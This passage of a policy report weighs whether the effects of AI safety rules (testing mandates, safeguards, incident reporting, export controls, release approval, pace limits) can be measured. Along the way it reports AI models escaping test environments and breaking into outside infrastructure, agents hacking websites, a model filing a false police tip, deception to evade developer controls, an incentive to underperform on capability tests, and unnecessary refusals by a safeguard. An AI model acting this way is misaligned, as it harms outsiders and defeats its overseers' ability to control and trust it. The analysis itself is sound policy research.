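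Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, similar to what researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, which avoids the problem of companies paying their own evaluators. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, although the poor result for Nvidia's model suggests that the partnership did not lead to favorable scoring.

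Even independent tests may be done with little effort. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will run tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries about the requirements themselves, because organisations that test only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. Both could be right, since a law can force a careless company to run a test, but it is harder to make the company want to find problems.

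### The case for requiring evaluations anyway

The best argument for a mandate is that it produces information even if nobody knows how much harm it will prevent. Casper and colleagues make this argument for documentation rules, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 in the same way. Developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, and government bodies can check their claims.

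A bad evaluation result is much more informative than a good one. The tests that reached real people in July proved that Mythos 5 could attack someone, though they did not establish how often it would do so in ordinary use. They also prompted experiments that found the same behaviour in other models. Regulators can therefore learn a lot about whether a danger is real from tests that would be useless for certifying that a model is safe.

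A legal duty can also produce evidence that voluntary testing leaves out. Hatheway argues that the public now depends on the discretion of a few executives. A law could require developers to run the same test with and without cues that it is a test, and to publish the difference in results, which would answer cheema's complaint. It could also give vetted evaluators protected access to records of real use, so they could compare test scores with later behaviour.

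The knowledge gained from a testing mandate matters more to the decision when the mandate's direct benefit is close to its cost. The earlier rule, which costs $100 million and targets a harm of $10 billion with a 5% chance of occurring, pays for itself if it succeeds at least 20% of the time. A testing mandate with the same cost would narrowly meet that threshold at the chain's average of 24%. If developers acted on 45% of worrying results instead of 55%, the average would be just under 20%, and the direct benefit would no longer cover the cost. Even a modest gain in knowledge could then justify the mandate.

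The argument does not support every mandate. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and a compulsory test that nobody learns from takes them away from better work. If a developer can choose its own tester, keep the report private and comply just by passing, the public learns almost nothing, and only the harm the mandate directly prevents can justify it.

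## Which other AI safety measures have knowable effects

Governments are also considering technical safeguards, security standards, incident reporting, liability, export controls on chips, approval before release and limits on the pace of development. Nobody has measured how much harm any of these prevents, but each has effects that come before any reduction in harm, some of which are easy to count.

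A seat belt law has three kinds of effect that can be measured. Police can measure compliance by counting the drivers who wear belts. Researchers can measure the effect on behaviour by checking whether belted drivers go faster, and the effect on harm by comparing road deaths before and after the law. AI rules have the same three kinds of effect, and success with one does not guarantee success with the next. For example, every developer covered by a law could install a filter, but the law would prevent no harm if every attacker switched to a model without one.

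### Required technical safeguards

A law could require developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, or to run separate software that blocks dangerous answers. An inspector with access to the system can check that these safeguards exist. Researchers can also measure how often attackers get past them, and developers regularly publish such figures.

Figures for how often attacks succeed go out of date quickly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt injection attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. Gray Swan's December 2026 figure for the most resistant model was 2.3% in 15 attempts. If attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt fell roughly fortyfold, from about 6.7% to 0.16%. Part of the drop may come from differences between the tests, and Gray Swan's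 figure is for the best model only. Still, a legislator who relied on the older figure would have been badly out of date after 13 months.

Even at the newer success rate of 0.16% per attempt, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has a nearly 80% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account. Progress against one kind of attack also does not carry over to others. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, found that developers were distributing models with expert-level biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people could consistently circumvent.

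How much a safeguard gets in the way of legitimate users can also be measured, but the number is easy to misread. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and a regulator who treated blocked requests as a sign of safety would have wrongly concluded that protection had got worse.

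Attackers who meet a good safeguard can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In a test reported by The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Switching need not make attacks much less effective or more expensive. In simulated break-ins described by Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 per attempt, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% at $2 to $3. Investigators could measure switching by recording which model an attacker used whenever they can identify it.

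Harm from cyberattacks is common enough to count, but the existing counts give different results. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* describes a Reuters survey of 16 security companies that found breaches up by 30% to 100% on the previous year, though Sophos and Huntress saw no rise, and Rapid7 saw more minor attacks but no more severe ones. Both results may be right, because the polls covered individuals and ended before a wave of attacks on organisations in October. Neither result measures the effect of safeguards, since attacks might have risen faster without them.

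A developer could estimate how much an additional filter reduces fraud by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its accounts a month before the rest, then comparing how much fraud investigators trace to each half. This would be reasonable because everyone would keep the existing protections and fraud is frequent enough for a difference to show. Regulators could not learn about pandemics this way. They can know how often a model refuses related requests, but probably not how many outbreaks the refusals prevented.

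### Security standards

Some proposed standards cover how AI developers protect their models from theft, and others cover how any organisation protects its network from attackers who use AI. Auditors can check whether an organisation has the required protections, but this doesn't show whether those protections would stop a capable attacker. AI has made that question more urgent and easier to study.

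Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with good defences and no deliberate way in. AISI told AI models to take control of the network's research systems, without further guidance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in early September, succeeded in every run it completed, and so did GPT-6.2 Astra. An official who tested a security standard against GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to approve it, but the approval would have been obsolete within months.

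The test made some things easier for the attackers. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. For about $17,000, researchers could measure how much a particular protection helps by running 50 attacks on a network with it and 50 on the same network without it. They could repeat the experiment whenever a stronger model appeared. Hardly any other AI safety rule can be tested so cheaply one requirement at a time.

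The effect on real harm is harder to measure. Insurers could compare claims from companies that meet a standard with claims from companies that don't, but careful companies are likely to adopt it first. A government could solve this by subsidising upgrades for small businesses and choosing the recipients by lottery. These methods would work less well for the theft of a frontier model, which would be rare and might go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

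### Incident reporting and transparency

A reporting law should at least make companies disclose incidents sooner than they do now. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, on 9 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew of this for weeks before it became public in September. Regulators can track whether such delays shrink, but only for incidents that eventually become public.

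The number of incident reports is a poor measure of a law's success. If companies report 20 of 100 incidents in the year before a new law and 36 of 60 in the year after, reports rise by 80% even though incidents fall by 40%. Definitions can change the count too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a draft federal law, unlike similar state laws, would count some events that harmed nobody. It also notes that the draft would leave out cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include.

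Regulators could estimate the total number of AI incidents the way ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose companies report 30 incidents, outside researchers independently find 20, and ten are on both lists. Companies have then reported half of the incidents the researchers found, and if they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60. This estimate will be too low if both lists mostly contain incidents that are easy to spot, which seems likely. Outside researchers do find incidents. For example, the research group Transluce traced two failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website and told the government about them in September.

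Anthropic said it was changing its training after the false police tip, but one company's response does not show what a legal duty would add. A regulator could judge whether reports are used by checking whether other developers fix the same fault after reading about it, and whether similar incidents become rarer. Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. The three states' laws will provide less evidence than three laws normally would, because they bind largely the same developers.

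### Liability

According to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. Making developers liable for the damage their systems cause is one such incentive, but legislators have given researchers few liability rules to study. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal framework in which liability is meant to enforce the other duties, and found that it stated liability as a single principle without a workable legal standard.

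Compliance is less meaningful for liability, which doesn't require developers to take specific measures. Researchers could instead count lawsuits and payments, and measure how long cases take. They could also look for changes in behaviour, such as companies spending more on security or withdrawing features, or insurers attaching conditions to their policies.

Economists have estimated the effect of medical liability by comparing American states that changed their laws at different times. The same method could work for hospitals or lenders that use AI, since most of them operate in one state and make common, countable mistakes. It would work badly for frontier developers, because they sell the same model in every state. A state law that made the model safer would reduce accidents in every state, so economists comparing states would find no effect.

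Courts are also slow compared with AI development. If a judgment takes three years, the model it concerns will be several generations old, and companies will have long been acting on their lawyers' predictions of what the law requires. There may never be enough cases involving catastrophes to show whether the threat of having to pay damages made a difference.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The safety argument is that fewer people will get dangerous abilities, and they will get them later. Trade records give a partial measure of compliance. Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Such estimates can miss chips that never appear in the records.

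There is also good evidence that the controls changed behaviour, though not in the way officials wanted. As the restrictions tightened, demand moved to countries near China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), because Chinese companies could rent time in foreign data centres on chips that they could not buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, but those shares are hard to interpret because they don't show who uses the chips in each country.

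A new rule is meant to close this gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

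The rule could produce useful evidence. Exporters have to obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If many Chinese customers rent the equivalent of 740 chips and hardly any rent 760, the rule has changed behaviour, but companies are probably splitting their orders among unconnected data centres.

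### Why the gap between models is not the effect of the controls

People often judge chip controls by how far Chinese AI trails American AI. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading models in October scored 171. They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

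These studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. A Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't published. American open-weight models also trail the frontier, even though export controls don't limit their developers.

Even a perfect comparison between the countries would not reveal the effect of the controls, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. If the gap is 6.5 months and would otherwise have been three, the controls added 3.5 months. If it would have been 6.5 anyway, they had no effect on it. If it would have been eight, they narrowed it by 1.5 months, perhaps because scarcity pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Money, talent and American companies' decisions about when to release their models also affect the gap. The narrowing that AISI found does not show that the controls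 failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

The policy has also kept changing. In January 2026 the US government began to consider some exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Ten months later it tightened the rules on renting. A model released this autumn may have used chips obtained under several sets of rules.

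A better approach would be to compare Chinese developers that depend on rented foreign chips with those that rely on chips inside China. If the first group falls behind the second after the February 2027 licence deadline, the new rule is a likely cause. There are few such developers, so the result would be rough, but more informative than the overall gap.

That result alone does not establish an effect on harm, because extra months help only if people use them. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. Controls that delay such a model by three months give software companies time to speed up their delivery of repairs, but the companies decide whether to do so.

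### Approval before release

The United States had something close to a trial of government approval in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend foreign access to that model and to Mythos 5, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The government was worried that people could jailbreak them. Both models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. Fable 5 returned with new request-screening software that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had validated. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, as Kumari reports.

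This case answers the question about compliance, at least for one American company. It also shows that a developer can add safeguards within three weeks when it cannot sell its model without them. The government could try the same jailbreaks on the old and new versions and publish both results to show how much those safeguards helped.

It is less clear what attackers did in the meantime. After Amazon reported the problem in Fable 5, its tests found the same behaviour in every frontier model it examined, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own, according to Resilient Cyber. Attackers could therefore still choose from several models with that weakness.

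The withdrawal could not have revealed an effect on harm either. If organisations normally reported 100 AI-assisted attacks a week, and 5% of the attackers would have used Fable 5 and had no substitute, the withdrawal would have prevented about 14 of 271 attacks over 19 days. The number of attacks over such a period would typically vary by about 16 in either direction by chance, so nobody could have distinguished the effect from chance. The model had also been public for only three days, so there was no normal level of misuse to compare with.

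Another problem with permanent refusals is that when a regulator blocks a model, nobody finds out what it would have done. A partial release, like that of Mythos Preview, produces better evidence. A study described by Mediafax compared 13 large American companies that had early access with 267 Chinese technology companies that had none. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per company each month, but the increase was only about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic had also chosen the participants, so they may have been better placed to benefit. Finding and disclosing flaws is good for security, but the study did not measure whether attacks declined.

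### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
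- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It exists only as a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though emergency powers to halt a model would come much sooner. They call the delay its biggest problem, and they are right on safety grounds. But the delay would give the government time to record how developers behave before the rules apply, the baseline that was missing in June. Companies might change their behaviour in anticipation, so the government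 would have to start recording early.

MONITOR would produce the clearest record of behaviour. Officials could count how many applications they refused, how many models developers changed to win approval, and how long each decision took. But these numbers would depend partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. A low refusal rate could mean that developers had become careful or that officials had no time to examine the models.

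### Limits on the pace of development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely the model behaves as its developers intend).

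Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a company has observed a waiting period if they can see its internal records, but this is hard to check from outside. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be harder to check, because someone has to choose how to measure them. On Epoch AI's general index, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 a few weeks later. Officials would have to decide whether an eight-point rise was too much, and a developer near the limit would have a reason to make its model do badly on the index's tests.

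How much a waiting period slows development depends on how long development takes. If a new generation takes 270 days to build, a 90-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by a quarter. If AI agents shorten the build to 90 days, the same wait cuts the number in half. Officials could calculate this for each company that follows the rule. They would have more trouble estimating how much faster a foreign competitor would move in response.

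Developers can partly measure whether a delay makes a model safer. OpenAI postponed its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of safety concerns. If a developer keeps a copy of the original version of a postponed model, it can run the same tests on both versions to see what the delay achieved. A delay before training starts is harder to assess because there is no earlier version to test. Comparing countries with and without delays would not show whether delays prevent catastrophes, because a dangerous model built in one country threatens the rest.

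### What expert ratings can and cannot establish

When measurements are missing, governments often ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The three they favoured most were incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas covered.

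Such a survey is a sensible way to list candidate measures, but it does not give a success rate, because someone who expects a measure to prevent 5% of harms and someone who expects 80% can both call it effective. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel avoided this problem by giving probabilities with and without safeguards. Those probabilities imply a 68% success rate, but that figure is still a judgement.

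Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they have read the same few studies and tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent experts. For 76 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three. A larger survey would hardly help, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3.

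Experts' ratings would be more credible if researchers could check some of them. For example, experts could predict how much a reporting law will shorten delays in disclosure before it takes effect, and researchers could later compare those predictions with the actual delays. Experts who predict compliance and behaviour well deserve some trust when they judge effects on harm, although they may not be as good at predicting harm.

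### Common harms and rare ones

The evidence on these measures mostly supports the expectation that their effects are easier to learn for frequent, small harms, such as fraud, than for rare, large ones, such as engineered pandemics. The Singapore Consensus gives this some support. It describes the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse images, a common crime, as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt the methods.

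To assess a measure's effects, officials need a comparison group as much as they need frequent incidents. Cyberattacks are common, but polls and security companies still give conflicting accounts of whether they are increasing. Rules that a government can introduce one hospital or business at a time are easier to assess than chip controls because they allow such comparisons. For rare catastrophes, officials can still learn whether companies obeyed a rule and how they responded to it. The table shows what officials could know about each measure.

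| Measure | Compliance | Behaviour of companies or attackers | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Could be measured by inspection | Measured in tests, but figures date within months; switching to other models could be measured | Could be measured for fraud; probably not for pandemics |
| Security standards | Could be measured by audit | Resistance to attack measured in simulations; could be measured for each requirement | Could be measured for ordinary breaches; probably not for theft of frontier models |
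| Incident reporting | Delays known for a few cases; share reported could be estimated | Could be measured by whether developers fix faults that others report | Probably cannot be measured, except for common incidents |
| Liability | Lawsuits and payments could be counted | Could be measured through spending and insurance terms | Could be measured for local users of AI; probably not for catastrophes |
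| Chip export controls | Smuggling partly measured | Shift to foreign data centres measured; effect on Chinese developers could be estimated roughly | Probably cannot be measured |
| Approval before release | Observed once, in June 2026 | Changes made to win approval could be counted | Probably cannot be measured for blocked models |
| Limits on pace | Waiting periods could be checked; capability growth is harder | Safety gains from a delayed release could be measured | Probably cannot be measured |

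## When a safety rule could increase the danger

So far, Policy U's success rate has been uncertain but at least 10%, so funding it was always better than leaving the money unspent. A real rule might instead make the harm more likely, which would give it a success rate below zero. At −30%, for example, a 10% chance of harm becomes 13%.

Suppose U's rate could be anywhere from −30% to 90%, while K's is still 40%.

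| | U between 10% and 90% | U between −30% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm U averts on average, if all rates are equally likely | 50 units | 30 units |
| Largest regret from funding U | 30 | 70 |
| Largest regret from funding K | 50 | 50 |
| U's share in the split with the smallest regret | 62.5% | 42% |

Averages and minimax regret both favoured U before, but they now favour K, as maximin already did. The switch happens once the bottom of U's range falls below −10%. Finding out U's exact rate is now worth 10.4 units, up from 5.6.

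Not knowing whether a rule helps or harms also weakens a common argument for regulation. If a cheap rule can only help, a large enough danger justifies it even at the lowest success rate it might have. If the rule might do harm, a greater danger increases both the harm and the good it could do. When the chance of catastrophe is 1%, U could raise it by 0.3 percentage points or lower it by 0.9. When the chance is 10%, U could raise it by 3 points or lower it by 9. Believing that AI is very dangerous therefore gives someone a reason to adopt U only if they also think U helps on balance.

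### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory to show how a safety rule could make a product less safe. Their model has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Events happen in a fixed order:

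1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, anticipating what the specialist will do.
3. The specialist can add to either but cannot reduce what the developer has provided.
4. The firms sell the product and share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

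If either firm refuses to take part, neither earns anything. A firm's costs rise with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

The simplest case, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked through in an earlier version of the paper, leaves out performance. Let *g* be the safety level the developer reaches and *f* the level of the finished product. If the firms share revenue equally,

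developer's profit = *f*/2 − *g*²

specialist's profit = *f*/2 − (*f* − *g*)².

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as it earned. The product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.4, which this one already exceeds. The developer can now save money by contributing nothing to safety. Without the rule, the specialist would respond by adding only 0.25, but the rule requires 0.4, and the specialist will add that much because a small profit is better than none. The developer receives half of 0.4 at no cost, which is slightly more than it earned before the rule, and the product is a fifth less safe.

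| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the finished product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the finished product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer's model, 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

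In this example, only standards between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more in revenue than it saved. At 0.5 or above, the standard prevents safety from falling below its original level.

More generally, a standard reduces safety in the model only if it applies to the specialist, the specialist does no more than it requires, and it is no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached without it. A standard that applies only to the developer never reduces safety in the model. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard reduces safety whenever both firms would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. When they let the firms negotiate how to share revenue, the harmful standards covered a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly.

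Regulation can also make the product safer and both firms richer, as in the last row. Each firm would gain if both contributed more, but they cannot rely on a private promise, because the developer knows that the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking it. A law that binds both firms solves this problem. Laufer and colleagues proved that setting both standards slightly above what the firms already do raises both profits, provided that investing in safety does not make performance much cheaper or much more expensive.

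A strict standard for the specialist alone produces the same level of safety in this example, but the developer takes all the profit. Developers therefore have a financial reason to lobby for rules that apply to their customers.

### Where the model applies

The model is most relevant to rules for specific uses of AI, which Howell prefers, because these usually fall on the companies that adapt an AI model. Most of the measures in the previous two sections apply to frontier developers instead. Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the European Union's AI Act has requirements for both. The Act's effect may therefore depend on how strict each set turns out to be.

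The model also assumes that the market rewards safety. This is reasonable for medical software, since a hospital will pay more for a product that makes fewer mistakes. But few customers will pay extra for an AI system that is less useful to someone else planning an epidemic. If nobody pays for some kind of safety, the firms in the model provide none, so a weak rule can't reduce it. They would also lose money by complying with a strict rule. The warning about weak standards is therefore more convincing for everyday errors than for catastrophes. However, real developers invest in preventing catastrophic misuse, partly to protect their reputations.

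Competition might weaken the effect, because a specialist who can choose between several developers will avoid one that leaves all the safety work to its customers. Laufer and colleagues think this is plausible, but they did not model it, and they offer no measurements from real AI markets.

They do describe a related case from the early internet. An American court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory post because the company moderated its forums. Another court had found CompuServe, which did not moderate, not liable. Congress intervened in 1996, partly because the two rulings gave companies a reason to stop moderating. The law was discouraging a precaution, though by a different mechanism from the one in the model.

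Weak rules may also affect which laws are passed later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* suggests that a weak law could make stronger ones seem normal or persuade people that the problem is solved, but it finds no clear evidence for either effect.

### False reassurance

A test can increase harm if people trust a model too much once it has passed. In the earlier example, a clean result from a test that catches 30% of dangerous models reduced the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to 7.2%. If people then gave the model 39% more risky work, they would face as much danger as before the test. With a test that catches 90%, they could give it about nine times as much risky work before the danger returned to its original level. False reassurance is therefore a much greater problem for weak tests.

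Researchers have studied this kind of reaction in other fields. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive when the law required seat belts, which reduced the law's benefit without eliminating it. It also cites evidence of rougher play in youth ice hockey after helmets became compulsory.

It is unclear how much a certificate would change people's trust in AI. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), security seals increased trust in online shops, but a 2024 study found that labels certifying AI systems had no effect. Another study suggested that labels increase trust only in systems that people do not already consider trustworthy. If so, a certificate may increase trust in an obscure model much more than in a famous one, which could be a problem if the obscure model had passed a poor test.

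### Development that moves abroad

Restrictions in one country could push users towards more dangerous models from another. Suppose a rule makes domestic models 40% less harmful, and the foreign alternatives are three times as harmful as domestic models were before the rule. If *x* is the share of risky use that moves abroad, total harm rises when

0.6 × (1 − *x*) + 3*x* > 1,

which is true once *x* exceeds one sixth.

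The American restrictions of June 2026 are an imperfect test of this, because users were already moving to Chinese open-weight models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the restrictions increased interest in those models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. However, AI Central's *The Undercut* dates the shift to February, four months before the restrictions. Price could also explain it, since a volume of text that cost $5 with GPT-5.5 cost $0.14 with one DeepSeek model. The restrictions probably added to the existing trend, because American companies' use of Chinese models surged while Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable.

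Such a shift is dangerous only if the replacement models are less safe, and they may be. The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in late 2025, did not mention any safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The company may have tested the model without saying so, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its safeguards.

All this concerns where people get their models, which can change within days. Developers take much longer to move abroad, so the restrictions, which lasted less than three weeks, are weak evidence about whether a permanent rule would drive them out. Laufer and colleagues leave that question to future research. A country can reduce the incentive to leave by applying its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based.

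### Development that stays inside companies

If a law applies only when a company releases a model, the company can avoid it by using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found this gap in a federal bill introduced in 2025. The California and New York laws cover internal use, but they leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

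Keeping a model inside a company prevents the public from misusing it but may increase other dangers. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change the company's code or start training new models. Outsiders are also less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

Companies already reserve some powerful models for internal use, but there is no sign that regulation is the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased system, "Model 2", which it described as one of many exploratory models and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use because of safety concerns, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic,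 OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A law that applied only on release would give companies another reason to keep models internal. Legislators can avoid this by applying the same duties to internal use.

### Tests and repairs that cause damage

There is more direct evidence that safety work itself can do harm. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had similar escapes. AISI's test in July, described earlier, also reached outsiders. No law required these tests, but a mandate would lead to more of them, some run by less experienced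 testers. A mandate that also required sealed test environments would be much less likely to cause such accidents.

Hurried repairs are another risk. According to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), AI now finds so many software flaws that Microsoft's November 2026 update fixed 1,235, compared with 63 a year earlier. That month, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, among others. Senator Mark Warner said there was "good reason to believe" that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

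The NSA outage is the strongest evidence for this, because the director of national intelligence attributed it to security patching. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix but didn't say what the fix was for. The aviation failure began with a router installed during a cable replacement. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and none of the outages resulted from an AI safety law.

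A law that set a deadline for repairs could increase the danger. Suppose a security fix installed on the day of a warning has a 4% chance of crashing the system. Each day of testing halves that chance, but each day of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. An organisation that takes three days faces a total danger of about 2%, and one that takes ten days faces about 5%. A law requiring same-day repairs would change both figures to 4%. If crashes and break-ins are equally bad, this would double the danger for the first organisation and reduce it for the second.

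### Why doing nothing may be no safer

Adopting a rule that could backfire can be better than doing nothing, although doing nothing may seem safer to an official. Suppose K is unavailable, so the choice is between funding U and doing nothing. If every rate from −30% to 90% is equally likely, U has a 25% chance of making matters worse but averts 30 units on average. Minimax regret also favours U, because the largest regret is 30 from funding it and 90 from doing nothing. Only maximin favours doing nothing.

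Nobody knows what will happen without a policy, though inaction seems neutral because the success rate compares adopting the policy with not adopting it. Companies might keep their voluntary safety promises or abandon them when a competitor does. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises governments for removing safeguards out of fear that a rival power will dominate AI, and argues that national security requires stronger rules. A government that rejects a rule because developers might move abroad should also consider what happens if every other government reasons the same way.

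Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic should apply equally to claims that a rule would do harm. Someone making such a claim should explain how the rule would cause the harm and give some reason to think it would outweigh the rule's benefits.

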